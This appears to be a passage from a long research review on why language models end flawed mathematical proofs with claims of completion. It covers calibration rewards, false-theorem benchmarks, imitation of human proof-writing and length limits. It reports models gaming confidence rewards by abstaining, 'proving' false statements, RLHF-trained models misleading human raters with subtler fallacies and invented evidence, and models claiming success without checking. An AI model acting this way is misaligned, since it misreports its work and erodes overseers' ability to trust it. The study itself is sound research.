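A model can also state its confidence as a number. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how a final-answer reward affects calibration and whether a different reward could improve it.

They trained copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Some copies learned from 20,000 questions in HotpotQA, a dataset that asks about supplied paragraphs, and others from 15,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math. In two thirds of the HotpotQA examples, the researchers removed at least one of the two paragraphs needed to answer the question. For each dataset, they compared a final-answer reward with the following one:

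$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2$$

Here $q$ is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

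Any gap between $q$ and $p$ lowers this reward, so the model does best by stating the true probability as its confidence. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

For a problem on which the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, the average rewards are:

| Response | Final-answer reward | With the Brier term |
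|---|---|---|
| Guess with 100% confidence | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Guess with 20% confidence | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" with 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier term, a guess marked as uncertain still earns slightly more reward than admitting failure, but a guess presented as certain earns much less than either.

The next table shows calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence. Zero is perfect. The "other questions" are from datasets that the copy did not train on.

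| Training questions | Test questions | Before training | Final-answer reward | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Other questions | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The final-answer reward improved calibration on the kind of question used in training but worsened it on other questions. The improvement came from higher accuracy, not more cautious confidence. On HotpotQA, the model was already extremely overconfident before training. It answered 39.7% of questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.53, so its average confidence was at most about 93%. After training, it answered 63.0% correctly with an error of 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

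Damani and colleagues also measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In mathematics, AUROC fell from 0.56 before training to 0.47 after training with a final-answer reward. After training with the Brier term, it was 0.67. A separate classifier, trained from the same base model to predict whether the final-answer copy's solutions were right, scored 0.78. The solutions evidently contained signs of failure that the copy's stated confidence did not reflect.

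The evidence for the strong claim is mixed. On mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 27%, so a user would see fewer confident errors even though the trained copy was almost always confident. On questions unlike those in HotpotQA, the accuracy of the copy trained on HotpotQA barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but its calibration error rose because it became more overconfident. The second result is the closer guide to proofs, which are also unlike the problems used in final-answer training, although those questions still had short answers.

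Reasoning itself does not always harm calibration. When the researchers asked the copy trained on HotpotQA with a final-answer reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. They also cite studies by Yoon and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues, which found that reasoning models can become better calibrated through introspection and slower thinking. But Mei and colleagues also found that deeper reasoning can increase overconfidence. Kirichenko and colleagues, who built a test called AbstentionBench, found that fine-tuning for reasoning often makes models worse at declining to answer.

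### Confidence rewards that models can game

A reward for expressing doubt can also teach a model to give up too easily. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with different confidence rewards. When they used the Brier score without an added reward for correct answers, a small Qwen model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets. A model can earn the maximum Brier reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", with 0% confidence.

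Combining the two rewards does not solve the problem if the Brier term has too much weight. With double weight, an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct, and is given with that confidence, earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. Giving up with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by abandoning every problem that it would probably get wrong. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, this reward cut the Qwen model's accuracy on hard questions to 9.6%, compared with 21.0% under a final-answer reward. On Big-Math, accuracy barely changed, so the model did not exploit the loophole everywhere.

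Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Stating the true probability is always a best choice, and a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward, when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for all } c, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the rewards as confidence approaches zero. For Damani and colleagues' reward, both fractions equal −2, and $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are both 0, so it passes. With double weight on the Brier term, $f(0)$ is −1 and $g(0)$ is 0, so a right answer with almost no confidence earns less than a wrong one.

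A final-answer reward also passes the test, but only because it doesn't depend on stated confidence. In theory, it neither raises nor lowers confidence. In the experiments, though, it generally left models more overconfident than the other rewards that pass. The weak claim is a natural explanation, since such a reward would leave existing overconfidence in place.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the Brier reward to several answers per question, each with its own confidence. These rewards still need a clear verdict on each answer. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, so their theorem does not cover a grade of 0.5 for a sound proof with small omissions.

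### "Proofs" of false theorems

A false theorem has no valid proof, so any claim to have proved one must be false. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, turned 504 problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements, and an IMO medallist checked them. One reversed the USAMO polynomial problem described earlier. It asked for a proof that the polynomial has only real roots, when at least one must be nonreal.

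The researchers tested ten models from 2025. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29.0% of the false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%. A panel of three calls to a smaller model classified the responses and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

Lack of ability explains part of this. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it could not solve the original problem, but only 21.5% when it could. Yet telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first lowered its overall rate by 34.1 percentage points. That model could often find the flaw but usually didn't check for it unless told to.

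Most of the models also accepted more false statements on proof problems than on answer problems of similar difficulty, by up to 22.5 percentage points, possibly because a model can work out the true answer to an answer problem and notice that it differs from the one it has to prove. However, Grok 4 and both DeepSeek models did the opposite.

Training on final-answer problems could contribute to this, because a model gets no reward for disputing a question that has a valid reference answer. But Petrov and colleagues cite earlier research attributing it to training on human preferences, which can favour persuasive but untruthful responses. All ten models had finished training before the test, so the results do not show which training stage was responsible.

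### From a number to "this completes the proof"

Confidence in an answer is different from confidence in a proof. A solver who has checked four sums of odd numbers might state 99% confidence that the first 50 odd numbers add up to 2,500. That confidence could be well calibrated if such guesses are nearly always right, but it isn't a proof. A model trained with the Brier term on answer problems could therefore report well-calibrated confidence in its answers and still end an incomplete argument with "this completes the proof".

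Models also state these numbers because a prompt asks for them, whereas they usually claim completion unprompted, as they did on the 2025 USAMO. The ordinary wording of an answer is a weak sign of whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

The false theorems are a more direct test of whether numerical confidence helps with proofs. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each problem from two Qwen models, asked for a confidence in each response, and kept either the most or the least confident one. Keeping the most confident response made little difference, though it would have removed many false proofs if the models had given them lower confidence. The only clear gain, 6.4 percentage points, came from keeping the larger model's least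 confident response, perhaps because that model gave lower confidence when it had found an error in the question.

Better calibration on final-answer problems is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a model's claims to have completed a proof are accurate. To apply the Brier reward to proofs, $p$ would have to be the probability that the proof is valid, and training would need a grader for the whole argument, as in DeepSeek's later work on rewarding models for assessing their own proofs honestly.

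## Could the models be imitating the way people write mathematics?

Imitation probably explains where some of these habits came from. In 2022 and early 2023, before final-answer rewards became standard in training, language models already gave bad justifications and ended failed proofs as if they had succeeded. Imitation is a weaker explanation for why models box a final answer on proof problems and guess from small cases. Imitation is also compatible with the weak claim, because a habit learned from human text could survive training if the reward doesn't depend on it.

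### How people write proofs

Mathematicians leave steps out on purpose. *Further examples of apodictic discourse, I* (2025), a paper on mathematical writing, notes that such gaps are common when readers can easily reconstruct the argument. A textbook might say that "clearly" n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)² and leave the reader to expand the bracket.

*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of deliberate gap. In an enthymematic gap, the author has worked through the whole proof but omits steps that the intended readers will not need. In an untraversed gap, the author has not checked every step. The paper cites Andersen, who interviewed mathematicians and concluded that published proofs may contain quite a few gaps that nobody has checked, but that these gaps are harmless.

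Other gaps look like oversights. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a project to put Euclid's *Elements* into a form that a computer can check, marked 17 gaps in Book III, though it acknowledges that what counts as a gap is subjective. Proposition 35 states that when two chords of a circle cross, the two parts of one chord have the same product as the two parts of the other. Euclid proves this when both chords pass through the centre and when neither does, but not when only one does. The missing case is easy to supply, because both products equal r² − d², where r is the radius and d is the distance from the centre to the crossing point.

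Many of the human proofs a model learns from skip steps, and the text rarely shows whether the author could have supplied them. Few are failed attempts, because people mostly publish the proofs that worked. Text that follows the word "Proof" nearly always ends with the theorem established, so a model that predicts likely text will tend to end the same way, whether or not its own argument supports the conclusion.

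Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* that training on text prediction gives a model little incentive to be logical or factually correct. It does give some, because valid steps outnumber invalid ones in published proofs and a model that can follow the argument will predict them better. But a model can easily predict a phrase like "it is clear that" without following the argument.

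### Could the model supply the missing step?

Readers accept "clearly" in a mathematician's proof because they expect the mathematician could fill the gap if asked. They have less reason to expect this of a model. In their survey, Dekoninck and colleagues prompted models not to skip steps or call them trivial, and instructed judges to assume that a model that did so could not derive the step. This is a sensible rule for marking, but judges who follow it can mistake a copied writing habit for a lack of knowledge.

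The grading policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats a gap as critical only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. A proof may skip routine algebra, but it fails if it appeals to a symmetry it has not established. The policy also lists a missing case as an error, so Euclid's proof of Proposition 35 might fail even though a competent reader could complete it.

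*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) proposes a more direct check. For each step, the checker tries to write a more detailed derivation that follows the same reasoning to the same conclusion, and flags a possible gap if it can't. Researchers could ask the model that wrote a proof to expand its own steps this way. Success would mean that the model could have supplied the details but left them out, as human authors do. With a reasoning model, researchers could also look for the missing step in its private reasoning.

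Tests with human proofs give a rough idea of which gaps models can fill. Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, deleted parts of proofs and had ChatGPT restore them. On tasks that required only filling gaps or stating facts, it mostly averaged above 3.5 out of 5. On olympiad problems, 75% of its attempts scored 2, the mark for an entirely wrong answer to a question it had understood. So ChatGPT could often complete someone else's argument when it couldn't produce its own. But a gap cut from a correct proof can always be filled correctly, which may not be true of a gap in a model's own proof.

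Models find longer gaps in proofs harder to fill. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) removed runs of steps, typically 11 or 12 long, from 200 proofs made up of equations. GPT-4o tended to fill the gaps with too few steps, and Claude Opus 4.1 filled one gap with 322 steps that were wrong and circular. Both models are now old, but they date from the same period as many of the models that graders caught skipping steps.

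### Proofs from before final-answer rewards

Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NaturalProver*, provide the cleanest evidence from models never trained with a final-answer reward. They fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 12,500 theorems and proofs from ProofWiki, a website where volunteers write proofs. The fine-tuning trained the models only to predict text, without any reward.

Fifteen mathematics students then marked the models' proofs of theorems from a test set of 100, step by step. The table compares plain fine-tuned GPT-3 with the best version of NaturalProver, which also received the titles of the theorems and definitions in the human proof and searched for a proof that mentioned them.

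| Measure | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Best NaturalProver |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs rated correct | 13% | 32% |
| Steps with an equation that does not follow | 24.6% | 21.9% |
| Steps with a citation that does not justify them | 18.0% | 10.3% |
| Steps that assume or skip something non-trivial | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Steps with a citation of something that does not exist | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Steps that cite the theorem they should prove | 2.2% | 0.9% |

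These models skipped steps outright only occasionally. More often, they attached a citation that did not support the step, much as later models appeal to a "well-known result". The rates are approximate because the students often disagreed with one another. We also can't compare these rates with the 2025 results, because those came from much harder problems.

Welleck and colleagues did not count completion claims, but their examples include conclusions with no argument behind them. One theorem states that the squares of the divisors of 24 and the squares of the divisors of 26 have the same sum, which is 850. NaturalProver wrote that 24 = 2³ and 26 = 2², both false, and then concluded that the two sums are equal. Fine-tuned GPT-3 ended its proof of a topology theorem by wrongly claiming that the result held "by definition". The human proof of that theorem only cites two other results, so GPT-3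 had learned from proofs in which a very short argument is normal.

Frieder and colleagues tested two January 2023 versions of ChatGPT on 709 prompts and GPT-4 on 170 of them, and mathematicians rated every response. The researchers report that the models "almost never expressed any form of uncertainty", even when completely wrong. The main exception was on olympiad problems, where ChatGPT sometimes named a method and said it would be hard to carry out.

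One exercise asked for a proof that the sum of two sets, A and B, is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. ChatGPT began with a point outside A + B. In the next sentence it wrote that point as a point of A plus a point of B, which would put it inside A + B. It still concluded that A + B is closed. On olympiad problems, it often tried induction but made obvious mistakes. We would expect this from a model that had learned what a proof looks like but could not write a valid one.

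These results show that final-answer rewards are not the only cause of unjustified steps and unsupported conclusions, though the rewards may still have affected later models. ChatGPT is weaker evidence than NaturalProver because OpenAI had trained it with human feedback and has not published its exact training data.

### Boxed answers

The solutions in the MATH dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, put the final answer in a box. A model trained on many such solutions could learn to box its answers without any reward. The small models that Singh and colleagues trained must have been boxing answers before the experiment began. This fits the imitation explanation, although the models' developers could have trained them to box answers in several ways.

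If models learned to box their answers from these solutions, Petrov and colleagues would be wrong about how models picked up the habit but partly right about where it came from. It would still come from problems that, as Frieder and colleagues point out, suit graders that check only the answer.

Boxes on proof problems are harder to explain by imitation. People don't usually box the conclusion of a proof, and ProofWiki ends its proofs with a small black square instead. A model that copied each kind of writing faithfully would box final answers but not proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro boxed an entire proof, so it must have carried the habit over from final answers. Fine-tuning on thousands of boxed solutions and few proofs could cause this, as could a reward that requires a box.

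Imitation of human solutions is also a poor explanation for QwQ's statement that a USAMO problem "requires a boxed answer". Those solutions contain boxed answers but no instruction to box them. Prompts in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often contain that instruction, so they are a more likely source of the statement.

Counting how often a model uses boxes on proof problems at each stage of training would help separate these causes. If the base model already boxes its proofs, the habit came from pretraining text. If boxes appear only after fine-tuning, the habit came from the worked solutions or their prompts. If boxes become more common during reinforcement learning, the reward probably strengthened the habit.

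### Learning from other models' solutions

Developers also fine-tune models on solutions that other models wrote. *Right Is Not Enough* warns that this could create a feedback loop, in which new models train on flawed solutions and reproduce the flaws. It found many flawed solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, but did not train a model on them to measure the effect.

Such a loop need not make reasoning worse each time. Developers often keep only solutions with right answers, and this filter favours valid reasoning for the same reason that a final-answer reward does. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, 50 valid and 50 flawed. If 90% of the valid ones and 30% of the flawed ones have the right answer, the filter keeps 45 valid solutions and 15 flawed ones, so the flawed share falls from 50% to 25%.

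A new model trained on those 60 solutions would still learn from 15 bad arguments, with nothing to mark them as bad. Filtering would also increase the share of examples that use a shortcut if that shortcut reaches the right answer more often than the average solution does.

This kind of fine-tuning combines the two explanations. The new model learns by imitation, but the solutions it imitates were filtered by their final answers, and the first model was often trained on final answers too. A model never trained with reinforcement learning may still have picked up habits that a final-answer reward encouraged in another model. Even a recent base model may have been trained on such solutions from the web. The proofs from 2022 are especially useful because few of these solutions existed when the models that wrote them were trained.

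### Learning from human approval

Training on human preferences could also produce confident prose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the main model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the raters lack the time or expertise to check a response carefully, it can earn a high score by looking right.

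Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading questions and programming. (The theorem about valid reasoning is by a different Wen.) For each reading question, a small model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

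The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on users' preferences between chatbot responses. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
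|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became more convincing, but their accuracy barely changed. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, with subtler fallacies and more believable invented evidence. The same changes would make a bad proof harder to catch.

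Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. On the reading questions, this is a final-answer reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less than the models trained for approval. Their arguments on the reading questions were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. In this experiment, persuasive writing came from rewarding approval rather than correctness.

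This is only indirect evidence against the strong claim as an explanation of confident tone, because the experiment included no mathematics. The model also stated its choice before arguing for it, so the argument could not help it find the answer, whereas in mathematics most of the reasoning comes before the answer. The closest parallel is the write-up that a reasoning model produces after it has reached an answer in its hidden reasoning.

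The programming result shows that automatic rewards can also teach a model to produce work that fools people, if the check is much easier than the task. The model received a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose these tests to mimic the few simple ones that raters tended to write. This resembles RLVR with an incomplete check, much like accepting the formula for odd numbers after two cases. After training, one incorrect program passed all four tests that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

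Human feedback might also help explain ChatGPT's confidence. Frieder and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, whether two versions of a statement were equivalent. ChatGPT replied yes without qualification, while Codex wrote, "I think they are equivalent, but I am not sure." One prompt isn't enough to show that human feedback caused the difference, especially since the two models differed in other ways. Models can also reach unjustified conclusions without human feedback, as NaturalProver did after fine-tuning on text alone.

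### Where the predictions differ

Imitation predicts that the habits existed before final-answer rewards, and the proofs from 2022 and 2023 support this for unjustified steps and unearned conclusions.

The imitation explanation also predicts that models will leave gaps where human authors do, mainly at routine steps. A final-answer reward would instead allow gaps wherever the justification does not affect the answer, even at essential steps. The wording that graders found in 2025, such as "trivial", is clearly human, but its placement often is not, since o3-mini used the word for essential steps. However, a model that had copied the word without being able to judge which steps are routine would also misplace it, so this evidence does not strongly favour either explanation.

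Final-answer rewards explain guessing from small cases better than imitation does. Published proofs rarely treat a few examples as proof of a general statement, but such a guess often earns full credit when only the final answer is graded. Models could still have learned the habit from informal online discussions, where people often spot a pattern and don't try to prove it.

If models learn their habits from examples, better examples should improve their reasoning even when the reward stays the same. Yu and colleagues found this on puzzles when they added worked examples before reinforcement learning. If imitation were the only cause, changing only the reward should make little difference. But when Mang and colleagues kept the same base model and changed only the reward, unexplained jumps became much rarer in solutions with right answers. Together these results suggest that models learn many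 of their habits from examples and that the reward affects which ones last.

Imitation of human text can explain a habit that a model has before reinforcement learning, but not an increase in that habit during it, because the model reads no new human text at that stage. Song and colleagues' models rarely admitted that they could not answer a problem even before training with a final-answer reward, which is consistent with imitation. Imitation cannot explain why they admitted it even less often after that training.

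## Could length limits or lack of ability explain it instead?

Lack of ability explains many of the gaps in models' proofs, and length limits probably explain some. Neither explains why a model presents an incomplete proof as complete, unless the model can't detect the gap. Sometimes it can't, but models also reject many of their own bad steps when given those steps in isolation.

### How length could remove steps

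A model's hidden reasoning and final write-up often share one cap on generated tokens, so long reasoning leaves less room for the proof. If a model uses 62,000 of its 64,000 tokens on reasoning and the proof needs 3,000, the proof stops partway through. The gap is then obvious, because the text ends before the words "this completes the proof".

A length limit could produce a proof that looks finished if software ended the reasoning early and made the model answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested this kind of cutoff on programming tasks by inserting an end-of-reasoning marker once the reasoning reached a set length. On a proof problem, the model would have to write up an argument it had not finished.

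A length penalty works differently, because it changes what the model learns in training. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens. The table compares a correct guess with a full argument for the same answer.

| Response | Tokens | Final-answer reward after penalty | Proof reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from small cases | 1,000 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Full argument | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

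Without the penalty, the final-answer reward would be 1 for both responses. With it, the guess earns more, so training would favour leaving out the justification. Under the proof reward, the full argument still earns more, even with the penalty. A length penalty therefore discourages justification most when the rest of the reward doesn't depend on justification.

A tight length cap during training can have a similar effect. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) notes that solutions count as wrong if they hit the cap before stating their answer, and that this is common when models reason at length. If the same thing happens in training, long arguments that are cut off lose their reward, so training favors shorter ones.

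A model can also work out a step in its hidden reasoning and then leave it out of the write-up. The judges of the 2025 USAMO attempts saw only the write-ups, so their marks can't show whether a model had found a step that its write-up lacked.

### Did the models run out of room?

Petrov and colleagues set a limit of 64,000 tokens for six of their eleven models. The limit applied to reasoning for Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash Thinking, and was a general token limit for QwQ and both versions of R1. The newer version of R1 scored about six times as high as the original under the same limit. The limit alone can't explain that difference, although it may have affected one version more than the other. The scores don't show how many attempts came close to the limit.

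Experiments that vary the token limit mostly measure right answers, not gaps in proofs. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) varied the limit on programming contest problems. The May 2025 version of R1 kept improving up to its token limit, while Qwen3-235B stopped improving after about 48,000 tokens. Dekoninck and colleagues had both models write proofs with a limit of 64,000 tokens. If the limit affects proofs the way it affects programs, raising it might have helped R1 but probably not Qwen.

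Much tighter limits sharply reduce accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped the outputs of six models at lengths from 256,000 tokens down to 1,000 and found large drops. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was 17% accurate when its reasoning stopped at half the usual budget, compared with 53% when it wrote no reasoning at all.

Reserving space for the answer doesn't necessarily help. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave a model 512 tokens and reserved the last 256 for its answer. The model's accuracy was 56.0%, the same as without reserved tokens and 31 percentage points lower than when it answered directly in 256 tokens. The model always had room to answer, so the loss came from poor reasoning under a short limit.

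More tokens do not always help either. On AIME problems, *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that some attempts never settled on an answer, even with more tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced the model R1-32B to reason for longer, and its accuracy fell from 53.8% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 48.2% at 12,000–16,000.

No one appears to have published the direct test, which is to raise the length limit on proof problems and count the unjustified steps. The closest evidence comes from proofs short enough that the limit should not matter.

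### Gaps in proofs that fit easily

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* introduced ProofGrid, a set of logic problems with proofs that software can check. The problems and their expected proofs usually take up only a few pages. One task has 200 problems, and in each the model must derive a conclusion from about ten premises.

Models left gaps anyway. In one proof, DeepSeek-V3 wrote, "Due to the complexity and length of the proof, detailed steps are omitted here". The researchers searched the proofs for comments with words such as "skip", "omit" and "brevity", and found such comments in 100 of DeepSeek-V3's 200 proofs, 65 of o4-mini's and 62 of o3's. DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini each proved only 2% of the problems, even when the checker allowed small errors, so they probably could not have supplied most of the steps they described as omitted.

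In another case, o3 returned no proof, on the grounds that a full solution would take several hundred lines. R1 solved the same problem in 62 lines and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 74. A model's claim that a proof is too long is therefore weak evidence that length was the obstacle.

### Why correct proofs are often shorter

On the same 200 problems, failed proofs tended to be longer than correct ones, whereas we might expect them to be short if models failed because they left out steps to save space. Averaged across models, the median length of all of a model's proofs was about 1.5 times the median length of its correct ones. For Grok 3 and o3-mini, the ratio was above 2.

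A model's correct proofs may be shorter than its proofs overall only because easier problems have shorter proofs. Suppose a model attempts ten easy problems that need 20 lines each and ten hard ones that need 100. It solves the easy problems in 20 lines each, but writes only 60 lines for each hard problem and fails. The median length is 40 lines for all its proofs and 20 for the correct ones, a ratio of 2, even though every failed proof is 40 lines too short.

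A second ProofGrid task shows how much this matters. It uses a Hilbert system, a style of logic with very few rules, in which even simple proofs are hard to write. For most models, correct proofs were again shorter on average than the model's proofs overall, but for six strong models, including GPT-5.2 and o3, they were longer. The researchers then took problems that at least three models had solved and at least three had failed, and divided each proof's length by the length of the shortest correct proof for the same problem.

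After this adjustment, wrong proofs were shorter than correct ones for 13 of 16 models. GPT-5.1's correct proofs averaged 1.38 times the length of the shortest correct proof, and its wrong proofs 0.59 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong proofs were longer, averaging 3.41 times, compared with 1.19 for its correct ones. The raw comparison is therefore poor evidence against the length explanation. The adjusted one isn't strong evidence for it either, because a model that can't work out the rest of a proof also stops early.

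Separating the effects of length and difficulty usually requires a test designed to do so. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), the length of the text given to the model and the depth of the required proof initially had a correlation of 0.97. When the researchers varied them independently, increasing either one lowered accuracy by a similar amount. So deeper proofs are harder even when the model has no more text to read.

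### Is the missing step in the hidden reasoning?

If a model's reasoning contains a step that its proof leaves out, the write-up is at fault. No published study appears to have compared reasoning with written proofs for a large set of olympiad proofs, but *Prove What You Can* (2026) offers a close parallel. Models solved logic problems written in ordinary English and listed the premises and earlier results that supported each step. An automated prover then checked whether the step followed from them.

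The prover rejected 21.5% of the 967 compound steps, which combine several inferences. In 25.5% of those rejected steps, the model's reasoning used a premise or earlier result that the model then left out of its list of support, compared with 4.2% of accepted steps. Other rejected steps relied on knowledge that the problem did not state.

In other cases, the reasoning itself is unsound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained a model on grade-school problems with reasoning that software can check. The reasoning was invalid in 0.5% of the model's correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. Doubling the amount of training did not change this. A fuller write-up would not have fixed those solutions, because the model had no valid argument to report.

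The USAMO write-ups suggest that the cause varies between models. Petrov and colleagues describe o3-mini's solutions as clear and well organised, so its "trivial" steps could result from too much tidying. Excessive brevity is a less likely explanation for Flash Thinking and QwQ, which often wrote chaotic solutions that mixed unrelated ideas, or for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes included its whole thought process in the proof. Proofs by the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro are also on average 3.5 times more verbose than necessary, according to *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026).

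### When a model cannot find a proof

Length limits and poor presentation don't explain some failures. In Problem 3 of the 2025 USAMO, Alice and Bob play a game, and the task is to determine who has a winning strategy. Most models gave arguments for Bob, but the correct answer is Alice. The models also tended to repeat the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

If a model hasn't found a proof but writes one anyway, that proof will contain an error or a gap. Lack of ability fully explains the flaw, but it doesn't explain why the model claims the proof is correct, because the model could say that it is stuck. For example, o3 returned an empty proof, usually with an apology, on 20 of the 200 ProofGrid problems, though it submitted incomplete proofs on many others.

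One failed attempt also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to find a valid proof. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems. A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini compared its own proofs in pairs and chose the best, the figure rose to 47%. The model could often find a valid proof within eight attempts, and it was fairly good at recognizing its better proofs.

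### When a model does not detect the gap

A model may claim that a flawed proof is complete because it checked the proof and couldn't detect the gap, or because it has learned to claim success without checking. A reader sees the same text in both cases. The two causes can also occur together, since a model that has learned to finish without checking will miss errors it could have caught.

Asking the model to check its proof helps to separate them. The ProofGrid researchers collected the steps of proofs that models had written for 300 problems, then asked the same model whether each step followed from the statements it cited. They summarised the results in an Epistemic Stability Index (ESI):

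$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\ln(1+5f)}{\ln 6}$$

Here $f$ is the share of proofs with at least one step that the model itself rejects. An ESI of 1 means that the model rejects no steps in any of its proofs, and 0 means that it rejects at least one step in every proof. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.62, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 0.27.

The researchers interpret 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance that a proof conflicts with the model's own judgments. That figure is too high because the formula uses a logarithm. Solving the formula for $f$ gives about 20% for GPT-5.2 and 54% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

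The figures for incorrect proofs alone are more useful. On those, GPT-5.2 had an ESI of 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.14, which means they could recognise a bad step in about 41% and 73% of their wrong proofs, respectively. Inability to detect errors can't explain those cases.

This doesn't show that the model noticed the error while it was writing. Judging one step separately is easier than keeping track of a whole proof, and being asked about the step prompts the model to look for a fault. The researchers conclude that models often have the skill to judge a step but fail to use it in a larger task. Other results fit this reading. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" far fewer false theorems when it was prompted to check the statement first, and DeepSeekMath-V2 improves its proofs by revising them repeatedly.

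If a model can check its steps but doesn't, that is compatible with the weak claim, because a final-answer reward doesn't reward checking steps that matter only to the proof. Imitating published proofs could also lead a model to skip this checking, because they rarely show the checking that went into them.

A model's internal signals might show whether it has information about a gap when it claims success. *Token Budget Saturation* trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on the state after 150 tokens of reasoning. The probe could predict which attempts would fail to settle on an answer. The paper suggests that the state may contain an assessment of how well the reasoning is going, which would count as doubt, but it may equally reflect a poor grasp of the problem from the start, which would not.

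A sharper experiment would train such a probe on expert-graded proofs, then apply it as the model claims that its proof is complete. Comparing good and bad proofs of the same problem would keep the probe from succeeding just by detecting hard problems. If the probe could not distinguish the good proofs from the bad, the more likely explanation would be that the model had not detected its errors. If it could, the model would have had relevant information that its claim did not reflect.

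Running this test before and after reinforcement learning would help evaluate the strong claim. If the probe stayed as accurate while false claims became more common, training would have changed what the model reports. If the probe became less accurate, training might have weakened the model's ability to detect gaps.

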